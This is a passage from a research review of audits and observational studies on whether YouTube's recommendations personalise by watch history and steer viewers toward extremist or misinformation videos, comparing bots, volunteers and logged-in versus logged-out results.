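Many auditors avoid creating accounts and rely on cookies, as Haroon and colleagues did. To test this approach, Chandio and colleagues grew four trees with puppets logged in to new accounts and four with puppets that had only cookies. All eight used the mainstream history and seed. Recommended videos averaged 9.20 million views for the logged-in puppets and 7.72 million for the cookie-only ones, but after subtracting the noise the effect was 0.05 million (−0.90 to 0.99). The mix of channels and the topics didn't differ significantly either.

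In a separate test, every puppet was logged in, but half of them deleted their watch history before opening the seed video. Recommended videos averaged 8.47 million views for the puppets that kept their history and 12.34 million for those that deleted it. The estimated effect of deleting the history was 2.65 million views (1.82 to 3.46 million), and the topics of the recommendations also changed.

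Together, these tests imply that YouTube still personalises recommendations for a logged-out browser that keeps its cookies. If the cookies had carried no history, those puppets should have differed from the logged-in ones about as much as the cleared accounts did, but the two intervals don't come close to overlapping. Google's cookie policy describes the mechanism, a YouTube cookie that "may enable personalized recommendations" based on past views and searches and that lasts for six months after the browser's last use.

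Logging in and having a history are therefore separate variables, with four combinations:

| | No viewing history | Viewing history |
|---|---|---|
| **Logged out** | New browser with no cookies | Browser that has kept its cookies |
| **Logged in** | New account | Account that has watched videos |

Haroon and colleagues' 100,000 bots had a history but were logged out, while the blank account in Laukemper's pilot was logged in but had no history. An audit that compares a used account with a new browser changes both login and history, so its results can't show which one caused a difference. The new results also don't support Ledwich and Zaitsev's assumption that anonymous and logged-in viewers get much the same recommendations, because Ledwich and Zaitsev assumed that the anonymous viewer had no history.

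In the German data, participants' recommendations lost all apparent connection to their past viewing when they logged out, which seemed to show that cookies don't carry a history. Both findings could be right. The participants had presumably built up their histories while logged in, so the record was tied to their accounts, whereas Chandio and colleagues' puppets watched everything while logged out, which tied the record to the browser.

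Chandio and colleagues conclude that a browser with cookies is "as good as a YouTube account", which goes further than their data support. Their interval for the effect of logging in runs from −0.90 to 0.99 million, so there could be a real difference in either direction. With the same mainstream seed, swapping one history for the other had an effect of 0.84 million, which they consider real. The test could therefore have missed a login effect of that size. They also ran it only with the mainstream history. Auditors of extreme content would want the same test with a fringe history and a fringe seed, where history seems to matter more.

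The accounts were also brand new. A real person's account may include years of subscriptions and likes, and YouTube says it may also use activity from elsewhere in the person's Google account. Cookies might therefore match a new account well but an old one badly.

Browsing other sites may also affect recommendations without an account, as the audit of cross-site tracking suggested, but the shift it measured was far too small to explain the history effects in other audits. The safest control is therefore a browser that has never visited any site.

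### Having a history at all

The test with cleared accounts comes closer than the others to comparing a user who has a history with one who has none. Its effect on popularity was about three times the effect of swapping the niche history for the mainstream one while keeping the same seed (2.65 million against 0.84 million). The ratio is rough because these were separate experiments with few trees, but it suggests that an audit comparing two groups of trained bots, as Haroon and colleagues did, can miss much of a history's effect.

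Without the watch history, YouTube seems to have fallen back on more popular videos. The deleted videos were popular too, but they were mostly about flat earth theories and similar subjects, so a puppet that had watched 32 of them had shown a fairly unusual interest.

A cleared account may still differ from a new one. YouTube says it doesn't base future recommendations on videos a user has deleted from their history, but Chandio and colleagues say they didn't check what else Google kept. Their result gives some support to Laukemper's pilot, which relied on deleting its test videos, because it shows that deletion has an immediate effect, though perhaps not the full effect the pilot needed.

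### Measuring how far one video moves the homepage

In *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube*, Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat (2023) directly compared personalised and unpersonalised recommendations. In February and March 2022 they ran thousands of bots, each starting with no cookies, and recorded about 300 videos from the homepage before and after every video a bot watched. At the time, the homepage still offered videos to browsers with no history.

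They first checked that YouTube would personalise anything for such bots. Children's videos were convenient because the researchers could label them automatically by looking them up on YouTube Kids, a separate service for children. After bots watched 20 videos from popular children's channels, the share of children's videos on their homepage rose from 6.3 to 58.5 per cent, with most of the change coming within the first three videos. For bots that watched random videos from the homepage, the share stayed the same. Watch history thus raised the share by about 52 percentage points in browsers that never logged in, which is better evidence that cookies carry a history than the indirect argument from cleared accounts. The test did not establish whether extreme videos would have a similar effect.

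Le Merrer and colleagues then built a simple model of a rabbit hole. The catalogue has 1,000 videos, including 100 of a special type, B. The recommender stores the last ten videos each user watched. If three of the ten were type B, each new recommendation has a 30 per cent chance of being type B. The user watches one of the recommended videos at random, which replaces the oldest of the ten, and the process repeats.

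This creates a feedback loop that eventually leaves every user with either only type B videos or none. The outcome is fixed once the user's ten remembered videos are all type B or all of other types. In the simulation, 31 of the 100 users started with no B videos in their memory, so they could never be shown one.

The recommender in this model doesn't increase the total amount of type B video people watch. Each new video has the same chance of being type B as the average of the ten before it, and users start with random histories in which that chance is one in ten. The average across all users therefore stays at one in ten. Most users see a little type B at the start, but by the end about a tenth see nothing else and the rest see none. An audit that reported only the average share would find no change, even though the recommender would now show some users only type B.

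If the model's memory held one video rather than ten, every user would be trapped after a single video, but choosing to watch one video of the other type would free them just as fast. A real system with a strong recency bias might therefore trap users quickly but also let them leave easily. The model's users can't leave because they never search, subscribe or ignore a recommendation.

Users in the same rabbit hole get similar recommendations because these come from a small part of the catalogue. In the model, two trapped users who each get 50 recommendations share half of them on average, while two users who see no B share about one in 18. Researchers can therefore look for rabbit holes by comparing users' recommendations, without first deciding which videos are extreme.

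To try this on YouTube, the team ran 5,438 bots that each watched five videos. The first came from one of 25 channels: five for children, five media outlets, and five from each of Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' three other groups. YouTube's autoplay feature, which plays the top recommendation next, chose the other four. The bots' homepages fell into children's, media and right-wing clusters, with 88 per cent agreement between the clusters and the labels. When the right-wing groups were kept separate, agreement never exceeded 77 per cent. Bots that started with Joe Rogan thus ended up with homepages quite like those of bots that started with white nationalists. The similarity alone isn't enough to tell whether YouTube showed Rogan's viewers more extreme videos or showed the white nationalists' viewers more ordinary conservative ones.

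### Strong and weak attractors

Le Merrer and colleagues also measured each starting video's attraction strength, which is the share of bots starting from it that have left the mainstream after a given number of videos. They defined the mainstream as the average homepage of bots that had watched nothing, and set a similarity threshold that 95 per cent of those homepages passed. A bot has left the mainstream when its homepage falls below that threshold.

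Almost every bot that started with a children's video or one from the technology magazine *Wired* left after the first video. Only about 45 per cent of those that started with The Golden One, an Alt-right channel, had left after two videos. Even bots that started with random videos from the homepage left more often than these did.

This fits badly with the idea that extreme videos have an especially strong effect on what a person sees. Le Merrer and colleagues suggest that autoplay may avoid extreme content and lead bots back to ordinary videos. But that can't be the whole explanation, since Alt-right videos had already changed the homepage less than children's or media videos after the first video, before autoplay had chosen anything. YouTube's demotion of borderline content might explain the smaller change, if the company also limits the recommendations that follow from watching such content.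 The system may also have had little viewing data to work with, since the biggest Alt-right channel in the study had about 41 million total views, compared with 49 billion for the biggest children's channel.

A weak pull after one to five videos doesn't rule out a strong one after 50. Leaving the mainstream is also different from reaching extreme content, as the result for *Wired* shows. The Alt-right channels in the sample are limited to those that YouTube had left open until 2022. The most viewed Alt-right channel had already closed, so the rest may be those that YouTube considered less objectionable. Repeating the measurement today would be difficult because new browsers no longer get a homepage from which to calculate the mainstream.

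### French politicians and viewers with no history

An empty history doesn't guarantee a moderate list. During the 2022 French presidential campaign, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, sent bots without cookies to YouTube's French news section more than 12,000 times. Each bot picked a random video there, let autoplay choose four more, and recorded the recommendations beside them. The researchers labelled politicians' own channels by party, with Jean-Luc Mélenchon's in the far left and Florian Philippot's in the far right. About 88,000 recommendations went to far-left figures and 15,000 to far-right ones, but only about 1,000 to the moderate left, centre and moderate right combined. (The paper also gives totals of 444,116 and 150,927, but these can't be right, because together they are almost twice its count for all independent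 creators.)

The imbalance was there from the first step, when the bots had almost no history, and grew only slightly as they watched more, so personalisation can't explain most of it. However, "far left" and "far right" describe the politicians' parties here, not the content of the videos, and the two groups received only about 8 per cent of all recommendations. Moderate politicians may also have appeared mainly on television channels, which the researchers didn't label politically.

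Figeac and colleagues call the pattern a structural bias, but they acknowledge that it may reflect which politicians were posting videos. Among the thousand most recommended sources, they found only five channels from the moderate left and two from the centre. If Mélenchon uploaded far more than his rivals and had a far bigger audience, a system that followed supply and demand would also have recommended him far more often. Measuring a structural effect would require a baseline, such as each group's share of views on political videos, which the study doesn't provide.

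## Real people's accounts under fixed rules, with and without personalisation

A trained bot has only the history its programmers gave it. Researchers have therefore asked volunteers to log in to their own YouTube accounts and click according to fixed rules, so that the histories are real but the volunteers' tastes don't determine what they click.

### Twenty clicks by rule

Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2022) studied recommendations on real people's accounts in the autumn of 2020 for *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*. According to the same team's Brookings summary, *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, 527 participants each installed a browser extension and opened a seed video picked at random from a list of 25. The list mixed political videos from left to right with music, gaming and sport. Each participant also got one of five rules at random, such as always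 clicking the second recommendation, and followed it for 20 steps while the extension recorded all the recommendations shown at each step.

Bisbee, Brown and colleagues (2022) used the same procedure and describe it in more detail in *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden*. They recruited people through Facebook advertisements and updated the seeds every week. They used the recorded pages to check whether participants had opened the right seed and clicked in the right position, and dropped those who hadn't. A typical participant saw about 410 recommendations.

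Because the researchers assigned seeds and rules at random, liberals and conservatives started from the same videos on average and clicked in the same positions. Any difference in what YouTube recommended to the two groups must therefore have come from their accounts, including their watch history, subscriptions and anything else YouTube had recorded about them.

Brown and colleagues placed videos on a left-right scale using YouTube links posted in 1,230 political forums on Reddit between the end of 2011 and June 2021, leaving out posts that members had voted down. A statistical method called correspondence analysis placed videos close together on the scale if the same forums shared them. Many videos that participants saw had never appeared in these forums, so the team trained a language model to predict a score from each video's title, tags and description. Like Haroon and colleagues' Twitter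 measure, this scale reflects who shares a video rather than how extreme it is.

### A small gap and a larger drift

By the last five steps, YouTube was recommending slightly more liberal videos to liberals and slightly more conservative ones to conservatives. The gap was statistically significant but very small, and the two groups' recommendations overlapped a great deal. The range of ideologies also narrowed along the trail, by an amount Brookings calls minimal.

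Everyone's recommendations also moved to the right, whatever their politics, and this drift was much larger than the gap. In The Markup's *Investigating YouTube’s Ideological “Rabbit Hole”* (2022), Megan Brown said the recommendations ended up about as far right as the *Wall Street Journal*, which few people would call extreme.

An invented example shows how the two results separate history from structure. Suppose both groups' recommendations start at an average of 0 on the team's scale of −2 to +2. After 20 steps, the average is +0.20 for liberals and +0.26 for conservatives. The gap of 0.06 comes from history, because the groups differed in their accounts but not in their seeds or rules. The average movement of 0.23 is structural, because recommendations moved in the same direction for people with opposite political histories.

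This separation is only approximate, because every participant had some history and anything those histories had in common would count as structure. For example, if most participants had recently watched election news, that could have moved everyone's recommendations in the same direction.

The drift is also hard to interpret without knowing the political balance of YouTube's catalogue. The political seeds covered the whole ideological spectrum, but if the average political video on the site is moderately conservative, trails from those seeds will tend to drift right even if the recommender doesn't favour conservative videos. The team couldn't tell whether the catalogue or the algorithm was responsible. According to The NESS's *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026), the team later suggested that YouTube may simply have more conservative videos, or that such videos may attract more views,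 watch time or likes.

### Fourteen people in a rabbit hole

Averages can hide a few people with very different recommendations, so the researchers also inspected each participant's trail. They found that 14 of the 527, about 3 per cent, ended up in a "rabbit hole". They defined this as receiving recommendations that were more liberal or more conservative than 95 per cent of all recommendations in the study, with a variance below 0.4.

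This definition is relative, so some videos will always be in the outer 5 per cent, even if nobody sees anything more extreme than a partisan talk show. The 14 people reached the edges of what YouTube recommended to this sample, but not necessarily white supremacist channels. The count also doesn't show that their histories led them to those edges, since a participant who started from a strongly partisan seed could have reached them with any account.

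### A larger sample without the gap

The version of the study that Brown and colleagues published in 2026 has 1,639 participants and a different result. Some participants followed a fixed rule, as before, while others clicked on whatever interested them most. YouTube showed Republicans somewhat more conservative videos than other people, but only when participants chose videos for themselves.

In 2022 the team concluded that the algorithm itself pushed people into mild echo chambers, but they now think users' behaviour was mainly responsible. The earlier comparison was between liberals and conservatives, while the later one was between Republicans and everyone else, so grouping moderates with liberals could hide a very small gap. But an effect of users' history that depends on how the researchers divide the sample can't be large.

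The later version also found that the ideology of the current video strongly predicted the ideology of the next recommendations. The two most recently watched videos mattered most, and the influence of earlier ones faded quickly. This fits Chandio and colleagues' finding that the starting video can outweigh a long watch history.

It also reveals a weakness in the design. After two clicks, the rule has selected the participant's two latest videos, so most of the trail measures how much their earlier history still affects recommendations after a series of arbitrary choices. History could have a stronger effect for someone who keeps choosing the kind of video they usually watch.

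The common drift towards moderately conservative videos and the narrowing both remained. Brown and colleagues looked for "radicalisation pathways", in which recommendations become both narrower and more extreme, and found none on average.

### More election-fraud videos for people who doubted the result

A broad measure of ideology can miss differences on a single subject. Bisbee and colleagues used the fixed-rule design to ask whether people who doubted the 2020 US presidential election got more videos about election fraud. Their model was:

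*y* = *β* × scepticism + week + seed + rule + error

Here *y* is the amount of fraud-related content recommended to a participant. The week, seed and rule terms mean that *β* compares people who took part in the same week, started from the same video and clicked in the same position.

YouTube recommended about 12 fraud-related videos out of roughly 410 (about 3 per cent) to the participants most worried about fraudulent ballots, and about four (1 per cent) to the least worried. These videos included news reports and rebuttals as well as false claims. Among the election videos the researchers labelled by hand, rebuttals of fraud claims outnumbered endorsements even for the most worried group, although endorsements made up a larger share for that group than for the others.

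The results concern misinformation rather than extremism, but they show that accounts can affect recommendations of a specific kind of content even when the average ideology of the recommendations barely differs. Haroon and colleagues' bots similarly received more recommendations from problematic channels, with almost no change in slant.

Bisbee and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of watching from those of subscribing. Some sceptics may have subscribed years earlier to conservative channels that began covering election fraud in November 2020. The researchers also asked about scepticism after the clicking task, so the videos could have influenced the answers. They think this is unlikely because participants spent so little time on each video.

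### The same German accounts, logged in and logged out

None of these participants repeated the task without their accounts. DataSkop, a German data donation in 2021, included that comparison. It ran from 15 July to 25 August, according to FH Potsdam, a German university of applied sciences. About 5,000 people donated data, but because of technical problems, each part of the analysis by interface covered only between 2,600 and 4,400 of them.

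The donation software ran the same tasks for every participant. It opened YouTube's playlist of top news stories, searched for seven political terms, and recorded the up-next lists beside selected videos. The table gives the main results.

| Feature | How it varied | Share from established news sources |
|---|---|---|
| News playlist | Of people who donated in the same hour, over 75% shared more than 90% of the videos | 100%, by definition |
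| Search, first ten results | Similar logged in and logged out, with some differences between users | About 74% |
| Up-next, first ten videos | About half from subscribed or previously watched channels when logged in, but no apparent link to these when logged out | 32% logged in, 68% logged out |

The playlist scores 100 per cent because interface counted every channel in it as established. The results come from logged-in users, but AlgorithmWatch's *YouTube cleaned its ‘news’ section… with content from Axel Springer* found that data donors saw mostly established sources whether they were logged in or not. More than half of the first five videos came from the newspaper *Die Welt*'s channel.

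The share of search results from established sources varied widely around the average. It was 98 per cent for "Scholz", the surname of a candidate for chancellor, but only 16 or 17 per cent for a query about whom to vote for, where one independent journalist's channel dominated. Logged-in and logged-out searches may differ more than the audit found, because the software ran both in the same browser session, with cookies active and less than a minute between queries.

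Up-next was probably the most personalised feature because viewers don't say what they want to watch next, so the system relies more on what they and others have watched. In search, people type what they want, and YouTube fills the news playlist from a limited set of outlets for everyone.

### When an empty history led to more fringe videos

In DataSkop, participants whose accounts had no watch history were the most likely to get the cluster of alternative-medicine and vaccine-sceptic videos beside the seed video on mRNA vaccines. On average, three of their first ten recommendations came from a list of 25 such videos, compared with none for participants with a watch history.

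In terms of *E*, the share was about 30 per cent without a history and close to zero with one, so the history effect was roughly minus 30 percentage points. Interface suggests that the current video counts for more when the system has no history. This may also explain why established news became more common after participants logged out, since that comparison seems to have used videos from the news playlist as seeds, and news videos tend to lead to more news. Recommendations made without a history can therefore be either reliable or fringe, depending on the seed.

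The clustering was not a coincidence. Interface drew 10,000 random sets of 25 videos that YouTube had recommended at least as often as those in the cluster. For each set, it counted the users who had three or more of the videos in their top ten. No set reached more than 250 users, compared with 273 for the cluster.

However, Interface did not assign the empty histories at random. Some participants had deleted their history or switched it off. The two groups were similar in age, gender, region and subscriptions, but they may have differed in ways that the data didn't capture.

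The 25 videos include a talk about walking in the forest and another about inflation, so "fringe" describes the cluster better than "extreme". One of its channels, TV.Berlin, is also on interface's list of established news sources.

### An ordinary window beside an incognito one

The cleanest comparison of the same people with and without personalisation comes from *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, by Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra, which covers misinformation about the 2020 US election, not extremism. For nine days, a browser extension opened two windows on the computers of 99 volunteers, one logged in to the volunteer's account and one incognito. The researchers treated the incognito window as free of personalisation.

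Each day the extension opened five seed videos in both windows, watched for two minutes, and followed the up-next recommendation five times. The seeds supported false claims about the election for the first three days, were neutral for the next three, and opposed the claims for the last three. Between these stages, the extension deleted the history it had created. It also ran 88 searches a day.

Search results were nearly the same in both windows, as in Germany, while the up-next trails were very different. To measure misinformation, the researchers scored each video in a trail +1 if it supported the false claims, −1 if it opposed them and 0 otherwise. They gave earlier videos more weight:

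score = Σ *x*ᵣ(*n* − *r* + 1) ÷ [*n*(*n* + 1)/2]

Here *x*ᵣ is the score of the video in position *r*, and *n* is the length of the trail. In a trail of five videos, the first has a weight of 5 and the last a weight of 1. If the first supports the claims, the third opposes them and the rest are neutral, the score is (5 − 3)/15, or 0.13.

The scores in the two windows did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.53). Personalisation changed which videos people got but had no detectable effect on the balance between misinformation and rebuttals.

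The test could still have missed a modest effect. Videos supporting the claims cancel out videos opposing them in the score, so a window with more of both could score the same. The program that labelled most of the videos was wrong 9 per cent of the time, and it classed fewer than 1 per cent of the 47,000 videos as supporting the claims. The incognito window may also have built up a short history of its own as it played each day's videos.

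An average across all 99 people could also hide opposite effects in different groups. In the logged-in window, independents got more misinformation than Democrats after supportive seeds, and Republicans got more than Democrats after neutral ones. Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra didn't compare these differences with results from the incognito window, so they can't say how much came from personalisation.

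The seed affected the recommendations more clearly than the account did. Trails from supportive seeds leaned slightly towards misinformation, while those from opposing seeds leaned strongly against it. The published frequencies imply that after a video supporting the claims, the next one also supported them about 2 per cent of the time for Democrats, 4 per cent for Republicans and 8 per cent for independents. After a video opposing the claims, the next one also opposed them about half the time.

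Much of that asymmetry probably comes from the seed videos' channels rather than the opinions they express. Several opposing seeds came from late-night comedy shows, and YouTube tends to follow one clip from such a show with another from the same show. Trails that began with *Last Week Tonight* contained, on average, less than one other channel. YouTube had also removed many of the videos supporting the claims before the audit began, so fewer were available to recommend.

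### What volunteers add and what they leave out

Real accounts have much more varied histories than bots. In the incognito study, 81 of the 99 participants subscribed to at least one channel, and one subscribed to 1,073. Competing interests within an account may help explain why history had smaller effects here than in the experiments with bots that watched conspiracy videos.

Researchers can't assign real account histories at random. They can trace a difference in recommendations to the account but not to any particular thing the person watched, and account holders also differ in age, location and much else that YouTube may use.

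The volunteers were unusual too. Most of Bisbee and colleagues' participants were Democrats, and they were younger and better educated than the US population. All took part on computers rather than phones. Many of the German donors found the project through a YouTube channel that had mentioned it. People who let a researcher record their YouTube pages may also be less likely than others to watch material they would be embarrassed to share.

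The trails were five or 20 clicks long. Twenty clicks in one sitting can show where the links lead, but a change that builds up over months of viewing would only appear if it were already in the person's history.

Such samples contain few people who watch extreme content, which is their biggest limitation for studying it. If one user in 200 regularly watched extremist channels (an invented figure), a sample of 527 would include two or three of them. Even if YouTube filled those people's recommendations with extremist videos, the averages would hardly change.

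## What real viewers are shown and click when left to browse

Experiments in which volunteers follow set rules about what to click show what YouTube recommends to real accounts, but not what the owners would have clicked. To learn that, researchers have to record people's ordinary browsing without interfering. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded the videos that 1,181 Americans watched between July and December 2020 and the recommendations shown beside them.

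### Who took part and what the researchers could see

The polling company YouGov surveyed 4,000 people and offered Chrome and Firefox users extra money to install a browser extension. Of the 1,181 who did, 778 came from a nationally representative sample, 97 from a group that had expressed strong gender or racial resentment in a 2018 survey, and 306 from a group that used YouTube very often. The researchers added the last two groups because their members were more likely to watch extremist videos, then weighted the results to reflect the adult population.

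Even after weighting, 51 per cent of the people who installed the extension were Democrats and 20 per cent were Republicans, compared with 37 and 31 per cent in the full survey. Most of the channels of interest were on the far right, so the sample may have included too few of their viewers.

The extension saved a copy of each YouTube video page that a participant opened, usually with 20 recommendations. The researchers identified subscriptions by whether the button under the video read "Subscribe" or "Subscribed", so they knew about a subscription only if the person had watched something from that channel. Their analysis leaves out homepage recommendations, where the bot experiments found some of the largest effects of viewing history.

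In a preprint of the same paper, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) explain how they chose the channels. Their "extremist" list has 290 channels, including those that the two logged-out audits had labelled Alt-right or White Identitarian and others identified by organisations that monitor hate groups. One channel belonged to David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader. Their "alternative" list has 322 channels from the Intellectual Dark Web, the Alt-lite, men's rights activists and critics of "social justice warriors". Joe Rogan's channel accounted for 22 per cent of the time participants spent on alternative videos.

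### A few people did most of the watching

Over the whole period, 6.1 per cent of participants watched at least one video from an extremist channel, and 15.4 per cent watched one from an alternative channel. Extremist channels received 0.51 per cent of all video views.

In total, 0.6 per cent of participants (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 4.6 per cent), or about seven people in a sample of this size, accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels. These people watched a median of 16 hours of YouTube a week across all channels, compared with 12 minutes for all participants.

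They also tended to have hostile attitudes towards women. Participants had said in the 2018 survey, for example, whether they agreed that women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain of discrimination. Chen and colleagues' model, based on the answers of 851 participants, predicts about five seconds of extremist videos a week for people with the lowest hostile sexism scores and 51 minutes for those with the highest. The second prediction is very uncertain, with a range from seven minutes to almost six hours. Racial resentment did not predict viewing once the model included hostile sexism, but the two were so closely correlated (0.84) that it is hard to separate them.

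Subscribers to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7 per cent of views of extremist videos. They watched these videos for an average of 14.6 minutes a week, compared with about two seconds for people who watched them without subscribing to any extremist channel.

### Recommendations beside extremist videos

YouTube's recommendations depended heavily on the current video. Beside an extremist video, 41.1 per cent of recommendations led to other extremist videos, or about eight in a list of 20, and another 13 per cent led to alternative ones. Beside an alternative video, 47.9 per cent led to alternative channels and about 2.4 per cent to extremist ones. Chen and colleagues found that recommendations to alternative or extremist channels were very rare beside videos from mainstream media and all other channels, which made up 96.4 per cent of views.

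About 3 per cent of participants were known to subscribe to an extremist channel. They received 44.7 per cent of all recommendations to extremist videos and made 49 per cent of the clicks on those recommendations.

According to the paper's abstract, non-subscribers rarely see such recommendations. This is right for the average non-subscriber, but more than half of all recommendations to extremist videos went to people with no known extremist subscription. Some may have had subscriptions the extension couldn't detect, and others may have subscribed to alternative channels.

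### Why subscribers' recommendations are hard to interpret

A subscriber who gets eight extremist recommendations in a list of 20 had already chosen a channel of that kind. The recommendations seem clearly personalised, but they help the subscriber watch something they asked for, which is different from introducing them to it. An earlier recommendation may have led to the subscription, perhaps years before, but the data can't show whether it did.

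Interpretation is harder still because the current video also affects what is recommended. Subscribers to extremist channels watch more extremist videos, and the lists beside those videos might be full of extremist recommendations whoever is watching. These viewers differ from others in both the *h* and the *v* of *E*(*h*, *v*), and nobody recorded what a person without a history would have seen beside the same videos.

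The logged-out audit by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues allows a rough comparison. Without an account, about 15 per cent of the video recommendations beside Alt-lite videos led to the Alt-lite or the Intellectual Dark Web, and 0.13 per cent led to the Alt-right. The nearest figures for Chen and colleagues' participants are 48 and 2.4 per cent. Viewing history could explain much of this difference. But Chen and colleagues used longer channel lists, so more recommendations could count, and their method gave more weight to whatever participants watched most. A popular channel such as Rogan's may have led mainly to more of its own videos. The data were also collected a year apart.

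### Counting rabbit holes

Chen and colleagues also counted how often a recommendation led someone to more extreme content that they hadn't already chosen. They applied four conditions in turn, so each row below includes only the cases that also meet the conditions above it.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
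| The recommended channel was of a more extreme type than the current one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person didn't subscribe to the recommended channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The participants made about 1.1 million video visits, so the last row represents roughly 110 cases. Only about 22 of them, involving 1 per cent of participants, ended at an extremist channel. The rest ended at alternative channels, a category that includes Joe Rogan's, so going from a music video to his channel would count.

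The conditions are strict in other ways. They miss anyone who found an extremist video on the homepage. They also exclude existing subscribers to one extremist channel whom YouTube led to several others, although that could be an important form of radicalisation.

Even the 0.17 per cent in the top row looks low. Alternative and extremist channels received about 3.5 per cent of all views, so this is only a twentieth of their total, yet at least 30 per cent of their views came straight after another YouTube video. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The extension may have missed some clicks on recommendations, or people may have reached the next video in another way, such as through a playlist. Chen and colleagues say their rabbit-hole counts are lower bounds, which seems right.

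### How people reached far-right videos from 2016 to 2019

All of this happened after YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019. For earlier years, the best evidence on real viewers comes from *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020), which *PNAS* published in 2021. It uses the market research company Nielsen's records of desktop browsing from January 2016 to December 2019. The panel included 309,813 Americans who had visited YouTube and together watched 21 million videos.

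The researchers classified 974 political channels using labels from the two logged-out audits. Their "far right" category includes white supremacist channels and those promoting conspiracy theories such as QAnon. The "anti-woke" category consists mostly of the Intellectual Dark Web and critics of "social justice warriors".

Far-right channels' share of all viewing time on YouTube rose from 0.17 per cent in 2016 to 0.30 per cent in 2019, but the number of people who mainly watched them for news did not grow. The anti-woke share more than tripled, from 0.31 to 1.02 per cent. Anti-woke channels did not seem to lead many viewers to the far right. Of the people who mainly watched anti-woke channels in one month, 2 per cent had moved to the far-right group by the next, while 6 per cent of the far-right group had moved the other way.

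Hosseinmardi and colleagues then looked at the page each person visited immediately before a video. The table gives the results as percentages of views.

| Previous page | Far right | Anti-woke | Centre | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 35.8 | 38.6 | 32.0 | 40.1 |
| YouTube homepage | 7.9 | 12.0 | 9.4 | 10.7 |
| Search | 6.4 | 7.5 | 13.8 | 10.5 |
| A YouTube channel or user page | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
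| Another website | 41.3 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 33.7 |
| Other YouTube pages | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.3 |

The paper emphasises that people were about twice as likely to arrive at a far-right video from somewhere other than a previous video. But those other sources include the homepage, which is largely made up of recommendations. If arrivals from the homepage and from previous videos are counted together, recommendations could have caused about 44 per cent of arrivals at far-right videos. The share for left-wing videos is 51 per cent, so recommendations don't seem to have been unusually important for the far right.

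The true share could be higher or lower. Someone who watches two videos in a row may have typed the second one's address. Conversely, a video that YouTube suggested in a background tab could look as if it came from an outside site.

Links from other websites were important in both studies. When people in the Nielsen panel went straight from a news site to a right-wing or far-right video, the site was right-wing or far-right about half the time (Breitbart, for example). Members of the far-right group were also about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to read far-right sites. In 2020, according to Chen and colleagues, 46.6 per cent of extremist views followed a visit to a page outside YouTube, including search engines such as Google, compared with 41.7 per cent of mainstream media views. Lightly moderated social networks such as Gab and 4chan preceded 9.3 per cent of extremist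 views, which is a lot for such small sites.

Chen and colleagues also report that 3.8 per cent of extremist views came from an alternative video, while only 0.8 per cent of alternative views came from an extremist one. They take this as a sign that people rarely move from more extreme to less extreme videos. But alternative channels had almost six times as many views as extremist ones, so the traffic was roughly balanced. The percentages work out at about 190 moves from alternative to extremist videos per million video views, and 240 in the opposite direction.

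### Looking for drift within a session

The Nielsen data record what people clicked but not what YouTube offered them, so Hosseinmardi and colleagues had to look for indirect signs of the recommender's influence.

They reasoned that if recommendations push people towards the far right, far-right videos should become more common as a viewing session goes on. They found no such increase. Far-right videos were slightly more common near the start of sessions with at least 20 videos, and made up a smaller share of long sessions than of short ones. Chen and colleagues also found no trend towards alternative or extremist videos in longer sessions.

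This is good evidence against a rapid slide in one sitting, but personalisation could work more slowly. A person might watch one far-right video on Monday and find two more on the homepage on Tuesday. Since 80 per cent of sessions contained only one video, much of any effect of viewing history would have occurred between sessions, where this test can't detect it.

Another result is consistent with a slower effect. People who watched four far-right videos in one session later increased their daily far-right viewing by about 31 seconds more than people who had never watched more than one in a session. Hosseinmardi and colleagues matched the two groups on past browsing, demographics and politics, but warn against interpreting the difference as causal because the first group may have become more interested before that session.

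### Preferences formed before the study, and rare cases

Both teams conclude that far-right viewing mostly reflects what people already want. The most serious objection is that those preferences may have come from earlier recommendations. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) points out that neither study rules out that recommendations first exposed viewers to the content. In the *Atlantic* article *Very, Very Few People Are Falling Down the YouTube Rabbit Hole*, Tiffany (2023) accepts that YouTube's crackdown seems to have worked but says the world will never know what was happening before it.

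Chen and colleagues largely concede this. They measured hostile sexism in late 2018, before recording any viewing, but YouTube could already have increased participants' resentment by then. The people most likely to follow extremist recommendations might also have subscribed by 2020, which would exclude them from the rabbit-hole count. The paper therefore makes no causal claims.

The Nielsen panel addresses part of the objection because it starts three years before the 2019 changes. If YouTube had been turning many people to the far right in those years, the far-right group should have grown, and it did not. Still, many panel members had probably used YouTube long before 2016. The group could also have stayed the same size while recommendations brought in new members and others left.

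Another objection is that averages hide rare but serious cases. Hosseinmardi and colleagues estimate that a third of a million Americans watched far-right videos in a typical month, and say their results reveal little about whether particular individuals were radicalised. Their own group, CSS Lab, acknowledges in a summary titled *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* that some individuals in the data did become radicalised. Chen and colleagues also accept that a very low rate of rabbit holes could affect many people on a site of YouTube's size.

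Brendan Nyhan, one of Chen's co-authors, thinks the concern about unwitting victims is misplaced. He told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that social media probably do more harm by inflaming and mobilising small groups with extreme views than by changing the attitudes of many ordinary users. On that view, recommendations to existing subscribers matter a great deal, even if they introduce nobody to extremism. Dartmouth's announcement of the study, *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube* (2023), also says that the findings don't exonerate YouTube, which hosts these channels and directs subscribers to their videos. A later experiment gave bots real viewers' histories to test how much recommendations add to what those viewers choose for themselves.

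### How ranking can change what creators make

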